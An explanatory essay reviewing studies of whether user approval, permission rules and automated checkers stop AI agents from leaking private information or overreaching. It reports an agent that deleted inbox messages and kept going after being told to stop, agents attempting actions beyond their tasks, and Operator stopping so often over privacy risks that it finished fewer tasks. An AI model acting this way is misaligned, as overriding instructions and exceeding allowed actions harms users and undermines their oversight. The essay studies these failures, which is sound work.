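Newer agents let users decide how often to approve actions. Anthropic's Claude Code has "allow", "ask" and "deny" rules for particular tools, commands and websites, and an auto mode with automated review, according to Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The software has to enforce these settings. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from her inbox and kept going when she told it to stop.

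Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. After a postponement described in Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, this requirement will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products. An assistant that answers personal email would not normally count as high-risk, so its users depend on whatever confirmations the product offers.

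### What approval depends on

An approval step protects privacy only if three premises hold:

1. The user checks the message for privacy without a prompt.
2. The user recognises a leak when reading it.
3. The user acts on it, by editing or rejecting the message.

The 2024 study by Zhang, Guo and Li counts most against the idea that people check for privacy leaks unprompted. Eighty-five people (Pattern A) rejected the agent's draft because it shared too much. Hardly any of the other participants mentioned privacy when explaining their choice, though some may have thought about it without writing it down.

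The 64 people in Pattern D cast doubt on whether people recognize leaks when they review a draft. They mostly kept harmful details out of their own messages but accepted a draft containing such details, which they later rated harmful. They evidently had some sense of what shouldn't be shared, but the study can't distinguish those who never looked for a leak from those who looked and missed it. Another 80 people, in Patterns C and E, rated nothing harmful even after the survey pointed out the sensitive items, so a reminder to check probably wouldn't have changed their choice.

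The study provides weaker evidence about whether people act on a leak they have seen, because participants couldn't edit the draft. The 29 people in Pattern F had disclosed in their own drafts everything they later rated harmful, but they may not have seen the harm while writing.

### The case for keeping approval

In the 2024 study, 63.7% of participants preferred to review the agent's message before it went out. One wanted to "fact-check and proofread the post before it's published under my name". Review can catch factual errors and an awkward tone as well as leaks, so it would still have some use even if it protected privacy poorly.

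Pattern A also shows that review can work. Fourteen of its 85 members had disclosed something harmful in their own drafts but still objected to the agent's. By the end of the survey, they were extremely uncomfortable with an agent that sends messages by itself, but still somewhat comfortable with one that writes a draft for them to send.

How well approval protects privacy also depends on the alternative. At least 216 of the 300 participants rated something in the agent's draft harmful, so if the agent had sent every draft without asking, the average subjective leakage rate would have been at least 72%. After people chose, it was 35% (both figures recalculated from the study's counts). Approval therefore protected privacy much better than automatic sending, but much worse than having people write their own messages, where the rate was 15.7%.

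### Watching an agent at work

Tang, Chen and colleagues, including Li, Zhang and Guo, tested a more continuous kind of oversight in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025). They built imitation shopping, social media and video sites, each containing one "dark pattern", a design that manipulates users into choices they might not otherwise make. One example is a consent box for data sharing that is already ticked.

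Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator doing eight others. Letting a recording run counted as approval, and skipping it counted as disagreement. In 10 of the 16 tasks, people avoided the dark pattern more often when supervising Operator than when working alone. They avoided it equally often in four tasks and less often in two. The paper's text reports an improvement in 14 tasks, but its table doesn't support that. Avoidance rose most for pre-ticked boxes, from 33% to 80%.

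Operator was probably responsible for some of this success. When it worked alone in an earlier part of the study, it avoided 11 of the dark patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Those five, which included confusing consent wording, buried terms and a needless demand to register, had the lowest avoidance rates when people supervised, ranging from 25% to 82%. People therefore struggled most where the agent was most likely to need their judgement. Each percentage is based on only about 11 people.

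Participants also noticed dark patterns less often when supervising, reporting none in 66% of supervised tasks compared with 59% of tasks they did alone. Several had looked only at the product Operator picked, which Tang and colleagues call attentional tunnelling. People often stopped a task because Operator did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, and so avoided dark patterns they hadn't identified.

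A short message is easier to supervise than a website, since all of its text is on the screen and nobody designed it to deceive the reviewer. But tunnelling could still matter, because a person who starts from the agent's draft may never ask what they would have written themselves. Asking that question may be why most participants left Michael's sick father out of their own messages to Emily.

### Checking the wrong thing

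People can also check carefully and still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people used a coding agent that sometimes produced a defect the supplied tests didn't catch. Participants made extra checks in 65 of the 71 tasks with such a defect but fixed it in only 28. In one task, the program ignored refunds when it calculated a member's bill. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

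The numbers don't apply to privacy, because a test can show whether code meets its requirements but often can't show whether a disclosure is appropriate. People can still make the same mistake with privacy. Someone can check the dates, spelling and tone of their holiday post, find no errors, and never consider whether to let strangers know which hotel they are staying in.

### Approving what the task didn't need

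Yan's preregistered experiment of August 2026 gave participants a simpler decision. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent attempted 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven went beyond those tasks. Each request described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved, so participants did not have to find a leak within a friendly paragraph.

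The 34 people who approved or denied every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones and allowed 94.1% of the required ones. Twelve let the agent read private messages, twelve let it read recent bank transactions, and seven let it post publicly that they were travelling. For another 44 people, a model handled eight routine actions and referred the other ten to them, including all seven overreaching ones. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions.

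These approvals weren't all mistakes, because Yan counted any action the task hadn't asked for as overreach, including extras a user might reasonably welcome. For example, 30 of the 34 approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight.

More telling evidence comes from another group, whose participants set rules for the agent. They received 56 requests for overreaching actions that they had earlier said the agent should never take, and they approved 24. Their earlier objections therefore didn't guarantee a refusal, though some participants may have had good reasons to approve once they saw the situation.

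The request to post about travel closely resembles the Facebook trip scenario from 2024. A leak inside a message should be harder to catch than a separate request, although people might refuse more often if their own accounts were at risk.

### Whether more control eases concern

In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 450 participants each wrote down real information they wouldn't want colleagues or relatives to know. The survey suggested examples such as a therapist appointment or credit card debt. An agent then spoke for each participant in a group chat with two simulated colleagues or relatives.

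The experiment varied how much the agent knew and how often it asked for approval. For 150 participants, the agent could see everything they had provided, and it wrote at least one message containing a secret for every one of them. The table shows what these people noticed and did:

| When the agent asked for approval | People | Noticed sensitive information | Removed at least one item |
|---|---|---|---|
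| Before every message | 50 | 31 | 30 |
| Only when software flagged a message | 50 | 34 | 28 |
| Never | 50 | 29 | Not possible |

The paper concludes that asking only about flagged messages helps users identify leaks. But chance could easily explain the difference between 31 and 34 people, and slightly fewer people in the flagged group removed something.

The main problem was that people didn't notice sensitive content. Nineteen of the 50 people who approved every message said afterwards that the messages contained nothing sensitive, even though they had listed the secrets themselves shortly before. The software also showed reminders when it detected sensitive content, although it missed some. People were much more reliable at acting on what they noticed. Of the 65 who noticed something and could edit, 58 removed at least one item. This result is more encouraging than Yan's, perhaps because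 the secrets were real and people could fix a message without abandoning it.

More control didn't necessarily make people less worried. Among those whose agents could see everything, people who approved every message were about as concerned about privacy as people who approved none. Those who saw only flagged messages were about 0.8 points less concerned on a seven-point scale, and they felt more in control even though they had less control. Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant requests for approval tire people, but this seems a weak explanation because each person had only five messages. People may have been reassured that something was checking for risks.

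That reassurance was partly misplaced, because the detector missed 24 leaking messages in the flagged group and the agent sent them without asking. These leaks affected 21 of the group's 50 members. A design can therefore reduce people's concern while still allowing leaks they have no chance to stop.

### Naming the leak before approval

In the 2024 study, Zhang and colleagues suggest reminding users of the relevant privacy norms as they review. An approval screen could name the sensitive item, the recipient and the person affected: "This message tells Emily that Michael's father was in hospital." The user would no longer have to think of privacy or search for the leak.

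The study didn't test such a screen, because participants saw this kind of information only after choosing a draft. The screen would probably help the 64 people in Pattern D most. If all of them had gone back to their own drafts, the average leakage rate would have fallen from about 35% to about 16%. That is a best case, since some would probably have kept the agent's draft because they found it useful.

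Yan's participants approved many overreaching actions even after reading exactly what data the agent wanted, so a clear description isn't always enough. The screen also depends on software finding the sensitive item first. If the software misses it, a screen with no warning might persuade the user that the message is safe. Frequent warnings can also keep an agent from finishing tasks. Zhang and colleagues note that Operator completed significantly fewer tasks because it stopped whenever it detected a possible privacy risk.

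### Rules that users write themselves

A user could instead decide in advance what an agent may share. In Yan's experiment, 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. They blocked only 40% of the overreaching actions. After adjustment, this was 20 percentage points lower than for people asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). Yan had added participants to this group after random assignment ended, but the result was similar among the participants who were originally randomized.

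People mostly postponed the decision by choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two overreaching actions and no required ones, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it. People couldn't know this when they set their rules, and a ban on all private data is a lot to commit to.

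Firm limits on what an agent can see can prevent leaks. In the autonomy experiment, another 150 people had agents that couldn't see the items they had marked as private, and none of those items leaked. This was an ideal case, because the agent didn't need those items to do its job. But an agent that schedules meetings around a therapy appointment has to know when the appointment is, even if it should never mention the therapist.

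*Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (2025) proposes a more flexible approach, in which the agent applies the user's past privacy decisions and asks the user only when those decisions don't settle a new case. This could save people from writing broad rules, but unclear cases would still depend on their approval.

### Automated checks

Software can also remove some leaks before the user sees the message. In *Privacy in Action*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced PrivacyChecker, which instructs the agent's model to list each flow of information in a task and judge whether each one is appropriate. PrivacyChecker cut the leak rate from 33.06% to 8.32% with GPT-4o and from 36.08% to 7.30% with DeepSeek-R1, without making the agents less helpful. Wang and colleagues also found substantially higher privacy risks with live tools and agents that communicate with each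 other than with fixed test cases.

The choice of model affects both missed leaks and false alarms. In the autonomy experiment, researchers checked all 2,250 messages by hand and found 377 that disclosed something a participant had marked as private. They then compared several models as detectors:

| Model | Leaking messages caught | Leaking messages missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (used in the experiment) | 316 | 61 | 3 |
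| GPT-5.5 | 370 | 7 | 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 358 | 19 | 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 361 | 16 | 42 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash is a smaller open model that could run on a user's own device, so the check wouldn't have to send private messages to another company.

These detectors worked without knowing which items each person had marked, so general judgement can evidently catch much of what individuals want to hide. But the survey participants had been asked for secrets, and a secret such as credit card debt is easier to recognise than a less obvious preference. In the 2024 study, 64 people highlighted something harmful that wasn't on the list of sensitive items, and a checker that followed the list perfectly would have missed it. A checker could also delete something the user wanted to say. *Privacy in Action* allows for this with an optional guideline that can include the user's own preferences.

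One advantage of general norms over personal ones is that they can protect people other than the user. A checker might flag the post about Michael's recovery even if the therapist sees no harm in it. But if the therapist can dismiss the warning with one click, Michael's privacy still depends on the therapist's approval.
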